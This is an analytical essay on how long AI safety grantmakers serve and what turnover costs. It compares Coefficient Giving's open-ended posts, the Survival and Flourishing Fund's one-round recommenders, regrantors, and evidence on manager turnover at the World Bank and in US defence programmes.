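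Experience probably matters most in active grantmaking. To start an organisation, a manager has to know which gaps are serious, whether anyone has tried to fill them before, and who might be able to. Muehlhauser expects this work, and the strategy behind it, to take up most of the staff time his team gains from its 2026 hiring round. As far as he knows, temporary recommenders at another funder do almost no active grantmaking and only respond to applications.

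Ajeya Cotra, who ran the technical grants before the present team, reached a similar view. She told 80,000 Hours that after months of forming her own opinions about a research area, she could help researchers find the best version of their ideas. In late 2023 she used this approach to write a call for proposals for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The call described the properties of a good test, with examples of good and bad ones, and led to $25 million in grants. She accepts that a sceptic could say she might have given away twice as much, with less effort, by picking the easiest opportunities in ten different areas.

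Most of this knowledge belongs to individuals. It is a reason for open-ended posts only if the individuals stay.

### Who ran the technical grants

Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, and Daniel Dewey was the first to lead its technical grants. Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019, according to Cotra's *New roles on my team* (2023), and Nick Beckstead later led a team of three, plus Asya Bergal half-time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021.

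For more than a year nobody was in overall charge. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, until both moved on to other work. Cotra describes the portfolio at that point as "somewhat orphaned".

Cotra had worked at the organisation as a researcher since 2016 but had never led a grant. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and hundreds of people lost money that its charitable foundation had promised them. Cotra made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks. By late January 2023 she was running what she calls a more normal programme, and Max Nadeau joined her that October. She began a four-month sabbatical in September 2024, came back as an adviser and has since joined METR.

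By then, Peter Favaloro had begun to build a second team beside hers. A critic had complained online that Open Philanthropy seemed to have perhaps one full-time manager for technical AI safety. Favaloro replied that its grants had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity" for a year or two, partly because the organisation had struggled to hire technical people. He added that staff had looked for missed opportunities and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Additional managers might therefore have had to help create good projects before funding them.

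The team had three programme managers in November 2025 and has grown since. Coefficient's staff pages show that Matt MacDermott and Aidan Ewart joined in January 2026, and that Erin Robertson and Ben Bateman, a chief of staff, followed in May. The table gives approximate lengths of service up to early December 2026.

| Person | Work on technical AI safety grants | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
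| Daniel Dewey | First lead | By 2017 to early 2021 | At least 4 |
| Catherine Olsson | Programme manager | About 2019 to 2021 | 2 |
| Nick Beckstead | Head of a team of three | About 2020 to 2021 | 1 |
| Holden Karnofsky and Asya Bergal | Interim cover, no overall lead | 2021 to 2022 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Lead | October 2022 to September 2024 | 2 |
| Max Nadeau | Programme manager | Since October 2023 | 3.2 so far |
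| Peter Favaloro | Founder of the second team, now director | Since about late 2024 | 2 so far |
| Jake Mendel | Programme manager, since moved to another AI team | November 2024 to 2026 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan | Director | Since about the start of 2026 | 1 so far |
| MacDermott and Ewart | Programme managers | Since January 2026 | 0.9 each so far |
| Erin Robertson | Programme manager | Since May 2026 | 0.6 so far |

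Several of these dates are uncertain. Dewey may have started as early as 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* shows that he had left by May 2021, when he began receiving grants himself. Cotra wrote in 2023 that she had been running the programme since January, but later told 80,000 Hours that she took over the whole portfolio in late 2023. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* describes her as leading it in 2024. The table uses her 2023 account, which she wrote closest to the events.

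It is also unclear when Favaloro took over from her. Coefficient Giving's page on Favaloro says that he leads the programme, but O'Keeffe-O'Donovan has the same title, Program Director, so they may share the job. Coefficient's website now lists Mendel on a team that prepares for the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, while MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* still places him on the technical team. Hazel Browne also works on the team, but her page gives only the date she joined Coefficient as a research fellow, June 2023. The biggest gap is people who joined and left without any mention, because staff pages list only current staff.

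### Where the memory is

None of the technical team's known current members seems to have made its grants before mid-2023. The decade of experience that Muehlhauser describes lies with colleagues such as Muehlhauser himself, with former staff and in the files.

The files on older grants may be less useful than a successor would hope. Cotra says that most technical grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety, with no detailed argument for how the research would help. She considers this reasonable, and she judged the renewals she inherited in much the same way. But someone who wants to know in 2026 why a line of research looked promising in 2018 may find only an opinion of the researcher. In its early days, the organisation also planned to publish its reasons for rejecting applications, which would have given later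 managers a record of near misses, but it gave up the idea.

The people above the programme managers changed too. By October 2023 the AI teams no longer reported to Karnofsky, and he later left. Cotra had relied on arguing with him about her work. She wrote a long memo proposing a new approach to technical grants and hoped the remaining leaders would challenge it. But they had less time and knew less about AI, and they let her go ahead without much discussion. She felt alone in the job, and within about a year she needed a break.

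Emily Oehlsen took over Coefficient's grants on AI and biological risks in about March 2025. The organisation brought in "an almost totally new leadership team" that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Cotra, back from her sabbatical, spent most of 2025 helping Oehlsen find out what Coefficient had funded and what had come of it. Her open-ended post made this easy, since she could change roles without leaving. When she then left for METR, Coefficient lost one of the few people who had known the technical programme before 2023.

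Coefficient has since sped up its decisions in ways that may make its institutional memory depend on even fewer people. Coefficient Giving explained in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the manager who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions are good for grantees, but if only two people have thought hard about a grant, any reasoning they didn't write down is lost if both leave.

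### Random departures and five-year terms

Suppose that a manager in an open-ended post is equally likely to leave in any month, however long she has served. If the average stay is *m* years and a grant lasts *g* years,

probability that the grant meets a change of manager = 1 − *e*^(−*g/m*).

If managers stayed four years on average, 39% of two-year grants would change managers before they ended, almost the same as the 40% under five-year fixed terms that everyone serves in full. For three-year grants, the figures are 53% and 60%.

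The table of tenures gives a rough check on the four-year figure. Five people left the technical team after an average of 2.2 years, including Mendel, who moved to another team. But that average leaves out people who are still there and may stay much longer. Everyone's service, excluding the interim cover, adds up to a little over 19 years, or 3.9 years for each of the five departures. At that rate, 40% of two-year grants would change manager before they ended.

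The average matches four years partly by luck. With only five departures, the usual 95% range for the average runs from under two years to almost twelve, and any forgotten leavers would probably bring the average down. The departures also weren't independent. If three people each stay four years on average and leave at random, the chance that all three leave in a given year is about 1%, yet all three left in 2021. Colleagues who share a boss and a job market tend to leave together, which leaves nobody to hand over to.

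Staggered fixed terms would make that kind of collapse less likely and help grantees predict when their manager will leave. If departures are random, a grantee has a 12% chance of losing its manager in any six-month period, however long the manager has been in the job. With a fixed term and no early departures, the manager leaves only on the scheduled date.

But people can still resign before a fixed term ends. If Coefficient imposed a limit on staff who already leave at random after four years on average, some would leave early as before and the rest would leave at the limit. A limit of *T* years would reduce the average stay from *m*, here four years, to *m*(1 − *e*^(−*T/m*)). The table applies this formula to the team of twelve used earlier.

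| Limit on service | Average stay | Replacements a year | Two-year grants that meet a change of manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 3.0 | 39% |
| 8 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 | 46% |
| 5 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 | 55% |
| 3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 | 75% |

A limit would do less harm if it persuaded people to stay longer than they otherwise would, as Helena Choi says it may have done for her at Hewlett. Without that effect, a five-year limit would make managers change considerably more often. It would also remove the few people who stay a very long time. In this model, managers with no limit serve four years on average, but 29% serve more than five years and 14% more than eight. Muehlhauser's argument depends on these long-serving managers, and he is one of them.

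### Keeping up with research

Managers who stay for a long time face the opposite risk, that their knowledge goes out of date. This matters at Coefficient, which said in its 2025 advertisement that it expects to rely on technical managers' own views about individual grants and often about entire research agendas.

Coefficient gets much of its new technical knowledge by hiring researchers. Mendel came from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. MacDermott came from the research organisation LawZero, and Ewart from a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Nadeau had researched the inner workings of image and language models. The team's leaders have broader backgrounds. Favaloro and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan trained as economists, and George Rosenfeld, who oversees the team, worked as a management consultant. These leaders can judge how well a manager argues for a grant,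 but they probably depend on the manager to notice when a technique no longer works on the newest models.

The advertisement lists keeping up with AI capabilities and safety research as one of the central tasks. Coefficient encourages staff to spend time on professional development and pays for it. Managers also learn on the job, because applicants describe unpublished experiments. In 2023, soon after Nadeau joined, Cotra told him that the role involves thinking deeply about which research the team wants to see and explaining it to researchers, and that knowing existing work well is very valuable for this.

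Talking about research is still different from doing it. A manager with dozens of proposals to read will struggle to keep up with new papers, let alone run an experiment. The advertisement sets aside no time for research, whereas a DARPA manager on loan may spend a day a week working for her home university.

Coefficient also takes temporary fellows through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They help investigate grants, interview outside experts and review the literature for new calls for proposals, with about as much freedom as a new manager. This gives the team some recent research experience without anyone having to leave, and lets both sides find out whether a researcher likes the work. It resembles NSF's use of rotators on a very small scale, although a fellow is usually much less experienced than a professor on loan and has less to teach permanent colleagues.

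### The shortage of programme managers

Well before its spending took off, Coefficient had trouble hiring. Muehlhauser said in a public question-and-answer session, *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), that after the first technical managers left, it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to make grants instead of doing more technical work. About three weeks into that year's hiring round, the technical team had 53 applicants and the governance team about twice as many. Eli Rose, another staff member, said that some earlier rounds had ended with no hires, and that others would have had none without their top one to three candidates.

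Technical grants have grown from about $25 million in 2022, by Cotra's estimate, to over $150 million in 2025, according to MATS. In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient routinely hired fewer people than it had planned to in its hiring rounds. It had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. He expected a new manager on the AI teams to move more than $30 million in her first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer manager, he says, that money will usually go unspent for another year.

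Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the advertisement for the same round, gives a lower average of more than $10 million per manager each year, but says many move over $50 million in their first year. The lower figure includes managers who work on biological risks. Both documents are recruitment material. The amount a manager moves also doesn't measure how much good she adds, because some of those grants are renewals that a colleague would have approved anyway.

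People can enter AI safety grantmaking with little experience. Muehlhauser names four people whom his team hired straight from university or around graduate school, and says they all moved a great deal of money and contributed to the team's strategy within 18 months. Experienced people who can manage such hires are harder to find. Coefficient has found some, including Caleb Watney, a think-tank founder who took charge of its US AI policy work in July 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). But other funders want similar people. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises for a founding grantmaker with deep technical knowledge of how to test AI models and make them safer.

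One commenter on Muehlhauser's post questioned whether there is a shortage of grantmakers. The commenter estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each, and thought one grantmaker could handle more. A Coefficient manager replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of people who could work in the field if someone funded them mattered more than the number already there. This is a fair answer for a funder that creates organisations, but it makes the shortage very hard to measure.

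Another commenter complained that organisations keep inviting applications from people they will never seriously consider. Coefficient's standards account for part of the shortage. In 2023, Rose tentatively thought they had been somewhat too high. If Coefficient could fill a vacancy with a weaker candidate, leaving it open is partly a choice. That choice may be a good one, since a poor manager can misdirect tens of millions of dollars.

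### Would fixed terms make hiring harder or easier?

The first argument that fixed terms would make it harder is that they would create more vacancies. In the model above, a team of twelve with a five-year limit would have to find 1.2 more people a year. If Coefficient couldn't find them, and each would have moved $30 million, about $36 million of grants would be delayed. Losing senior staff would do the most damage. A five-year limit would have removed Muehlhauser in about 2024, soon after he had hired several junior managers.

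Short terms would also interrupt the supply of future managers. Nadeau joined in 2023 as a program associate, and MATS now lists him as a program officer. Coefficient expects some program officers to supervise several people. A three-year limit would have made him leave just as he became able to relieve the most serious shortage.

Fixed terms might still attract researchers who would never apply for a permanent job. The people who ran the technical grants in the early years were willing to do it for a while, and several then went back to more direct work. Cotra says she would probably apply to a research group instead of a funder if she were starting again. Someone like her might be glad to spend three years making grants if she could plan her return from the start. Three years would also be long enough to be useful, since Muehlhauser's junior hires became productive quickly, but it would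 leave little time to see a new organisation through its early years.

A fixed term can also help the employer hire. For several years after 2019, Muehlhauser put off expanding his team because his strategy kept changing and he didn't want to hire people into jobs that might disappear. He now calls this a mistake and wishes he had started by 2021 at the latest. He could have offered two- or three-year appointments with much less worry, because nobody would have expected the jobs to last.

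However, a researcher can already take an open-ended post and resign after three years. A fixed term adds an understanding that leaving is normal, and perhaps a promise from her old employer to take her back. Coefficient could provide most of this by telling candidates that a three-year stay is welcome and by paying research groups to keep jobs open. It could also offer fixed terms to researchers who ask for them, without forcing anyone else to leave.

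Other obstacles have nothing to do with the length of the job. Rose said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy couldn't compete with AI companies on pay, and Cotra agreed that having to reject people and decide with little feedback makes the work stressful. A fixed term would change neither problem, and a team of short-term researchers would still need experienced managers. Coefficient could find out how much an end date matters by asking strong candidates who turned down its offers whether they would have accepted the same job for three years.

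## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: grant recommenders hired for one round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the shortest terms in AI safety funding. It appoints outside experts, called recommenders, to judge the applications in a single grant round. They keep their jobs, work on the round for a few months at most, and leave unless SFF invites them back. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. He has helped direct about $150 million through SFF to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

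SFF distributed $2 million in its first round, in late 2019 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). In 2025, twelve recommenders proposed grants worth $34.3 million, above the planned $10 million to $20 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The money went to 89 organisations, with about 86% of it going to work on AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). For 2026, SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement (*SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*).

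### From application to grant

An application first goes to about 40 "speculators", who can make small grants quickly. Each has a budget of around $250,000, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, a call for applications by Shapira (2026), one of the 2026 recommenders. An applicant normally needs one of these grants to enter the main round.

Six recommenders then work on the main track and three on each of two special tracks, one for freedom and one for fairness. In 2026 the organisers asked them to skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50. For each of these, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The recommenders then discuss and revise their curves. Tallinn draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much he values sending further money through them. Software combines all the curves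 into a list of grants, which he can adjust. Applications to the 2026 main round closed in April, and SFF expected to announce the results in September and pay by the end of the year.

A small example shows how the curves become grants. Suppose Tallinn trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally and gives each $150,000 to direct. A laboratory and a policy group have applied. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks a dollar would do, on a scale of their own choosing.

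| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the laboratory | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Ana on the policy group | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben on the laboratory | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Ben on the policy group | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Both think the laboratory's first $100,000 is the best use of money, so each pays half of it and has $100,000 left. Ana now prefers the policy group (6 against 3) and gives it the rest of her money. Ben still prefers the laboratory (7 against 5) and gives it the rest of his. The laboratory ends up with $200,000 and the policy group with $100,000.

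If Tallinn trusted Ana more, and gave her $250,000 and Ben $50,000, they would split the shared cost five to one, so the laboratory would get about $133,000 and the policy group $167,000. Ana can't increase her influence by giving everything a higher score, because only the order of her own scores matters. The example uses the cost-splitting rule described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), the announcement of a newer platform built on the same process. It leaves out some of SFF's refinements, such as an artificial recommender that averages everyone's curves.

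No recommender has a veto, so an applicant needs only one or two recommenders who strongly support it. In 2025 PIBBSS, which Nora Ammann had co-founded, received a recommendation of $1,014,000. The three Freedom Track recommenders accounted for $1,002,000 of it. Those three directed $14 million in total, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The six main-track recommenders directed $15 million.

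This makes the choice of recommenders very important to grantees. According to a reply to the 2026 essay *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a round has six to twelve recommenders, of whom three to six have usually served before. If the pool stays the same size, a grantee that owes its money to one recommender therefore has at best about an even chance that she will serve again the next year. In the earlier model of open-ended posts, where people stay four years on average, a manager has a 78% chance of still being there a year later.

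### What thirty hours can cover

SFF tells recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. If all twelve had kept to that in 2025, they would have directed about $95,000 per hour. A Coefficient manager who moves $30 million in a working year of 1,800 hours directs about $17,000 per hour. The comparison favours SFF because it leaves out the time of speculators and paid staff, and because recommenders often work much longer than 30 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has served four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he sometimes spent several times as long. He still felt "starved for time" in 2026, although he already knew the process and many of the applicants.

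A first-time recommender known as Zach published a harsher account of the same round, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The organisers had asked recommenders to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. He doesn't think he read any application in full. One experienced colleague at first drew curves that gave no value to money beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, but changed some of them when Zach objected. A recommender who thought he might be that colleague said the curves made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

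Recommenders can bring very recent knowledge of AI, since they keep their jobs while serving. But Zach found that many lacked experience of making grants, and the organisers explained the rules for matching other donors' gifts only at the end. A recommender who serves once has to learn the software and the curves in the same few weeks she uses them. Returning recommenders can skip most of this learning, so a bad experience matters to SFF if it discourages people from coming back.

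Short appointments make it easier to complain. One reader said he couldn't recall a foundation's grantmaker ever publishing such a critique of the foundation. Oliver Habryka defends the process, which he helped build, because recommenders criticise one another's judgements in front of the funder, while a foundation's staff share a reputation and have reason to present a united front. Zach replies that recommenders compete for the funder's money, which gives them an incentive to say whatever he wants to hear.

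### Alexander and Muehlhauser

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes been an SFF recommender, commented on Luke Muehlhauser's appeal for applicants, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He asked why Coefficient should be short of programme managers at all. SFF, he wrote, takes people who have been in the community for a while, gives them a month or two, and moves millions of dollars to groups that "seem good and underfunded". He argued that if this works, the job is easy and Coefficient should be able to do it too, but if the job is hard, SFF does more harm than good and should stop. He named five organisations, including METR, MATS and Palisade Research, that he thought could make good use of another $10 million.

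Muehlhauser replied the next day that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient. More money might do some good, but less than Coefficient requires of its grants. Its needs may have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting for a renewal that nobody has time to assess.

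Muehlhauser said he didn't know many of SFF's latest grantees, and that Coefficient was happy to fund many of the others generously. He had specific information that made him doubt some of the grants, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same decisions. He added that SFF does almost none of the active grantmaking that he mainly wanted more staff to do.

Alexander assumes that temporary recommenders either choose well or do harm. They could also choose fairly well but miss a great deal, as Zach believes they do. Before Tallinn had decided the 2026 grants, Zach guessed that SFF gets more than half the value that a better system would get from the same budget, and he considers it clearly better than nothing. If he is right, SFF should continue and Coefficient could still use more staff.

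Alexander's list also tests recommenders' judgement less well than it seems to. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five organisations, most within the past year, so both funders already agreed that these were good groups, and the disagreement was over how much more they should get. In 2025 SFF recommended $2.8 million in total for four of the five, including $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS. Choosing a group for a grant of that size is much easier than deciding whether it can spend another $10 million well.

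But Alexander shows that a lack of staff can't explain every gap. Of Muehlhauser's four reasons, only the last two would disappear if he had more managers. If Coefficient declines to fill a gap because the extra money would do too little good, it could lower that standard without hiring anyone. A reader asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of recruiting. Julian Hazell, one of Muehlhauser's managers, answered in June that the field as a whole was already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before.

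Muehlhauser's reply is most convincing on active grantmaking. A recommender who will be gone in three months can't promise a founder money or help a new organisation through its first year. In a reply to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, one person who has tried active grantmaking without an assured budget wrote that each grant takes at least days of work, and more often weeks or months, which is easily wasted if no funder has agreed to pay. SFF partly addressed this in 2024 by setting up an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications, but the committee works separately from the recommenders.

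None of this is evidence against terms of three to five years. DARPA's managers recruit researchers and build programmes within such terms. The obstacles for an SFF recommender are that she has only a few months and no authority to commit money.

His point about private information is harder to judge, because he didn't give examples or say how many cases he had in mind. Zach confirms that recommenders don't normally see what professional programme managers know about applicants. To measure how much this matters, Coefficient could have its managers go through SFF's recommendations after a round closes, mark each one they disagree with, and note whether the reason is something SFF's recommenders couldn't have known. Two such cases among 89 grants would hardly count against temporary recommenders, but twenty would be a serious problem. A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient share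 some of its information with SFF, which would reduce the problem as far as confidentiality allowed.

Finding out whether recommenders choose well would take longer. Both funders could score the same applications from 2023 without seeing each other's scores, and independent assessors could then look at what the applicants achieved. The assessors would learn most from the applications the funders disagreed on. Applicants that neither had funded would still be hard to assess, because many will have closed.

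### Who remembers an applicant

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* says that SFF "has no institutional knowledge". The reply that gave the number of returning recommenders called this an overstatement, citing the speculators and the paid staff of Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the rounds. The speculators stay from year to year and see applications before the recommenders do, so they may well remember an applicant from the previous round. SFF can also show old applications to new recommenders.

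Tallinn has been the main funder for years and sees how each recommender argues. According to Shapira, speculators and recommenders who pick good projects get larger budgets in later rounds. This preserves a judgement about who chooses well, which is useful to a funder who replaces many of his advisers every year, but it preserves much less about the applicants. A new recommender can't learn from her predecessor's larger budget that a director missed his last three deadlines.

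Some recommenders keep their own records. Mowshowitz takes extensive notes, and he published his findings on organisations from two rounds in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) so that other donors could use them. He warned that he had not had time to investigate all the promising applications seriously. SFF publishes the amounts that each track recommended for each successful applicant, and *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists grants that SFF's recommenders would make with more money. These lists are more open than most foundations' records, but they omit the reasons for the amounts, so a new recommender can see that PIBBSS did well in 2025 without learning why.

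Even with these records, nobody at SFF has the job of following an applicant from one year to the next. Zach attributes this to SFF's structure. A Coefficient manager can tell a grantee that its renewal depends on hiring a finance director, and check a year later whether it did. An SFF recommender can only say she would like the grantee to hire one, and the grantee doesn't know whether she will have any influence next time.

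### Regrantors and part-time fund managers

A regrantor is a person who receives a budget from a donor, typically for a year, to grant as she sees fit. SFF's speculators have a similar role. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, while the main round was still months from a decision. A regrantor can get to know a founder and commit money immediately, so she can do some active grantmaking, but only as much as her budget allows.

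She also has another job and may neglect the budget. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* says that many of the best regrantors on Manifund, a platform that hosts such budgets, seem inactive, and that the quality of the rest varies greatly. An applicant may not realise that nobody with a budget has looked at the proposal. This is one reviewer's impression, but a foundation would soon notice if a full-time manager stopped making grants.

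Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, is meant to combine individual budgets with SFF's method. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and evaluators in the next round recommend funding the same project, the first $10,000 refills her budget, so she can keep making grants as long as later evaluators agree with her. Habryka planned a round every three months, with evaluators earning 2% of the money they direct. With more frequent rounds, evaluators who stay on would get more practice and remember applicants better. But the percentage rewards them for moving money, so a funder has to hope they care more about their reputations than the fee.

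Part-time fund managers, such as those at the Long-Term Future Fund, also keep other jobs but stay on between grants. They can recognise an applicant who was turned down last year, and they can keep doing research, which full-time managers at Coefficient find difficult. They have little time to recruit founders or visit grantees, but one who stays for five years may still know her grantees better than a full-time manager who leaves after two.

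## What a change of manager does to projects and grantees

No AI safety funder appears to have published a comparison of grants that kept their manager with those that lost one. The closest measurements come from the World Bank, which lends to governments for projects such as roads, schools and power lines, and rates each project when it ends. Each project has a manager, called a task team leader, who negotiates the loan, supervises the work and reports on its progress.

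*Good countries or good projects* (Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay, 2013) covers more than 6,000 of these projects, evaluated between 1983 and 2011, and finds that success varied much more between projects in the same country than between countries. An earlier version of the study found that the project leader's identity explained about as much of the variation in ratings as the country did, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Learning and Results in World Bank Operations* (2014). This doesn't show what happens when one leader replaces another. The Group adds that leaders with good ratings may have had better teams.

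### Better managers and more managers

Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay (2015), in *Good Countries or Good Projects*, used 2,756 projects at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank (ADB) to separate the effect of a manager's track record from that of turnover. They measured track record by the success rate of the manager's other projects, giving more weight to those she had managed for longer, and turnover by the number of managers a project had divided by its length in years. Their estimates adjust for the country's growth and policies, the project's size, planned length and delays, and any problems the manager reported in the project's first half.

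At the World Bank, each additional manager per year was associated with a 13.3-point lower chance of success. The average project had only 0.44 managers per year, so one more per year is a large increase. A five-year project with two managers instead of one has an extra 0.2 per year, which corresponds to a 2.7-point lower chance of success. The table compares this with the estimate for track record. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

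| Difference between two World Bank projects | Chance of success, all regions | Chance of success, Asia only |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's track record one standard deviation better | +6.0 points | +7.0 points |
| Two managers instead of one over five years | −2.7 points | −4.1 points |

If these figures reflect cause and effect, a funder would gain from replacing an average manager with a clearly better one, even partway through a project, but would lose by replacing her with someone equally good. A fixed term forces the change whether or not the successor is better.

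Turnover had no measurable effect at the ADB, where managers stayed on a project for an average of 1.6 years, compared with 2.9 at the World Bank. *Managing Turnover*, by Heinzel and Tobin, cites the version of the study published in 2017 as finding harm at both banks, but the 2015 estimates show harm only at the World Bank.

### Troubled projects may lose their managers

A project in trouble may lose its manager because she asks to leave or her supervisor replaces her. Such a project would have more managers and a worse rating even if the change did no harm. Bulman and colleagues suggest that this happens more at the World Bank, while changes at the ADB have more to do with how the institution runs. If so, the ADB's result is the better guide, and changing managers does little damage.

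But their explanation is speculative. Another possibility is that ADB managers leave too soon to build up much knowledge that their projects could lose. The ADB estimate also rests on only about 374 projects, too few to rule out a modest harm.

Adjusting for early trouble only partly helps, because managers rate their own projects and tend to be optimistic. They reported problems in 13% of World Bank projects during the first half of the project, but 26% ended with an unsatisfactory rating. Some managers could therefore have left projects they knew were failing but had never reported as failing.

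Government ministers are a useful comparison because they usually lose their posts for reasons unrelated to any one World Bank project. The Center for Global Development examined education projects in 114 countries and found that projects that went through more education ministers tended to get worse ratings. Political instability might cause both, and a delayed project has time to go through more ministers. The link was much weaker where the Bank supervised the project well, so a steady funder may partly make up for turnover among those it funds. An AI safety grantee that changes its director is probably at more risk if its programme manager leaves in the same year.

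Heinzel and Tobin call the evidence on turnover "surprisingly limited" and argue that its effect depends on how it happens. In earlier work, they found that unexpected departures of World Bank leaders were associated with worse purchasing practices and more complaints to the Bank's Inspection Panel. They now plan to show Bank staff descriptions of imaginary projects, randomly varying whether the leader left on schedule and whether she gave her successor a proper handover. Random assignment would rule out reverse causation, but the answers would show what staff expect to happen, which may differ from what does happen.

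Handovers at the World Bank have often been poor. In a 2014 survey by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, only 15% of staff said they had learned a substantial amount from handover notes or exit interviews. In one extreme case, a new project leader took a project to the Bank's board without ever speaking to the previous leader. The group's *Learning in World Bank Lending* reports that leaders still find the notes uneven and prefer conversations, especially for sensitive information about clients.

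The Bank has increasingly given projects more than one leader to deal with this. Annual departures per project rose from 0.4 in 2014 to 1.2 in 2023, but only about 0.1 per project a year happened without an overlapping co-leader. The evaluators still consider the rise alarming, because clients can lose a person they trust even when someone else knows the project. They don't test whether co-leaders prevent bad results.

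Turnover could matter more or less in AI safety grantmaking than in World Bank lending. A World Bank loan has a stated objective and a government to carry it out, and the project leader supervises closely. A foundation's programme manager may hardly speak to a grantee between decisions, so her departure may have little effect on research already under way. The danger is greater when a grant comes up for renewal, but these studies don't measure that.

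### Four-year tours that lasted two years

*The problem of program manager tenure in DoD*, a post on the blog Acquisition Talk, traces the US military's efforts since the 1950s to keep the managers of its weapons programmes in place for longer. Committees in 1956 and 1963 recommended that managers stay for five years. In 1965 a Defense Department directive required at least three years, but it had little effect.

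In 1984 Congress legislated four-year tours for weapons programme managers. A congressional subcommittee later found that the average tour had fallen to less than two years and concluded that the services had "flouted the law". More rules and signed agreements on tenure followed, but by 2008 the average among the major programmes surveyed was 17 months. That was less than half the time it took to develop a weapon, so at that rate a weapon would go through at least two changes of manager during development.

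Officers had good reason to leave, because they needed varied experience and military schooling to win promotion. They might move four times in four years. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told the Senate that promotion to general or admiral often cut a manager's tour short. Civilian managers also left early for other jobs, but less often.

This makes reverse causation harder to allow for. Turnover will look less harmful than it is if officers are promoted out of successful programmes, and more harmful than it is if commanders remove officers from failing ones. The tenure figures can't settle the matter because they don't compare the results of programmes whose managers stayed with those whose managers left.

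Acquisition Talk notes that many celebrated programmes, including the atomic bomb, the Sidewinder missile and Hyman Rickover's naval reactors, had long-serving managers. But these are famous successes, and there might be just as many long-serving managers whose programmes failed. Success could also have helped the managers keep their jobs.

The strongest argument for longer tours is accountability. A manager who promises a cheap weapon in five years gets the credit for starting it, while her successor must explain the delays and overruns. The successor can fairly say that she didn't make the promises. The first manager therefore has little reason to estimate cautiously, and a supervisor will struggle to tell whose decisions caused the failure.

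An AI safety manager on a short term could face the same problem, because many of her grants would end after she left. If she will soon need another job, starting a large, exciting programme may help her more than a careful refusal that nobody hears about.

But a manager who stays may still not be honest about her failures. World Bank leaders' optimistic ratings suggest that people are slow to report trouble in projects they still run. A newcomer may find it easier to stop a bad project, as DARPA argues. According to the 2014 evaluation, some former leaders also made handovers harder by refusing to acknowledge problems.

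A funder can instead keep updating a manager's track record after she leaves, by writing down who recommended each grant and what she expected, then asking someone else to assess the result. Bulman and colleagues' measure of track record shows how to divide responsibility for a project among several managers, although an AI safety funder would also want to give extra weight to the original grant decision. The record would influence a departing manager only if future employers asked to see it, which they might in a field as small as AI safety.

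Weapons programmes are a poor model for a foundation grant, since they are far larger and military careers have unusual rules. They resemble DARPA programmes more closely, because both have contractors, milestones and successive managers. Weapons programmes also show that a minimum stay is much harder to enforce than a maximum one. ARIA can decline to extend a director's contract, but neither it nor Coefficient can make someone stay for five years if they are offered a better job.

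### What grantees say about a new contact

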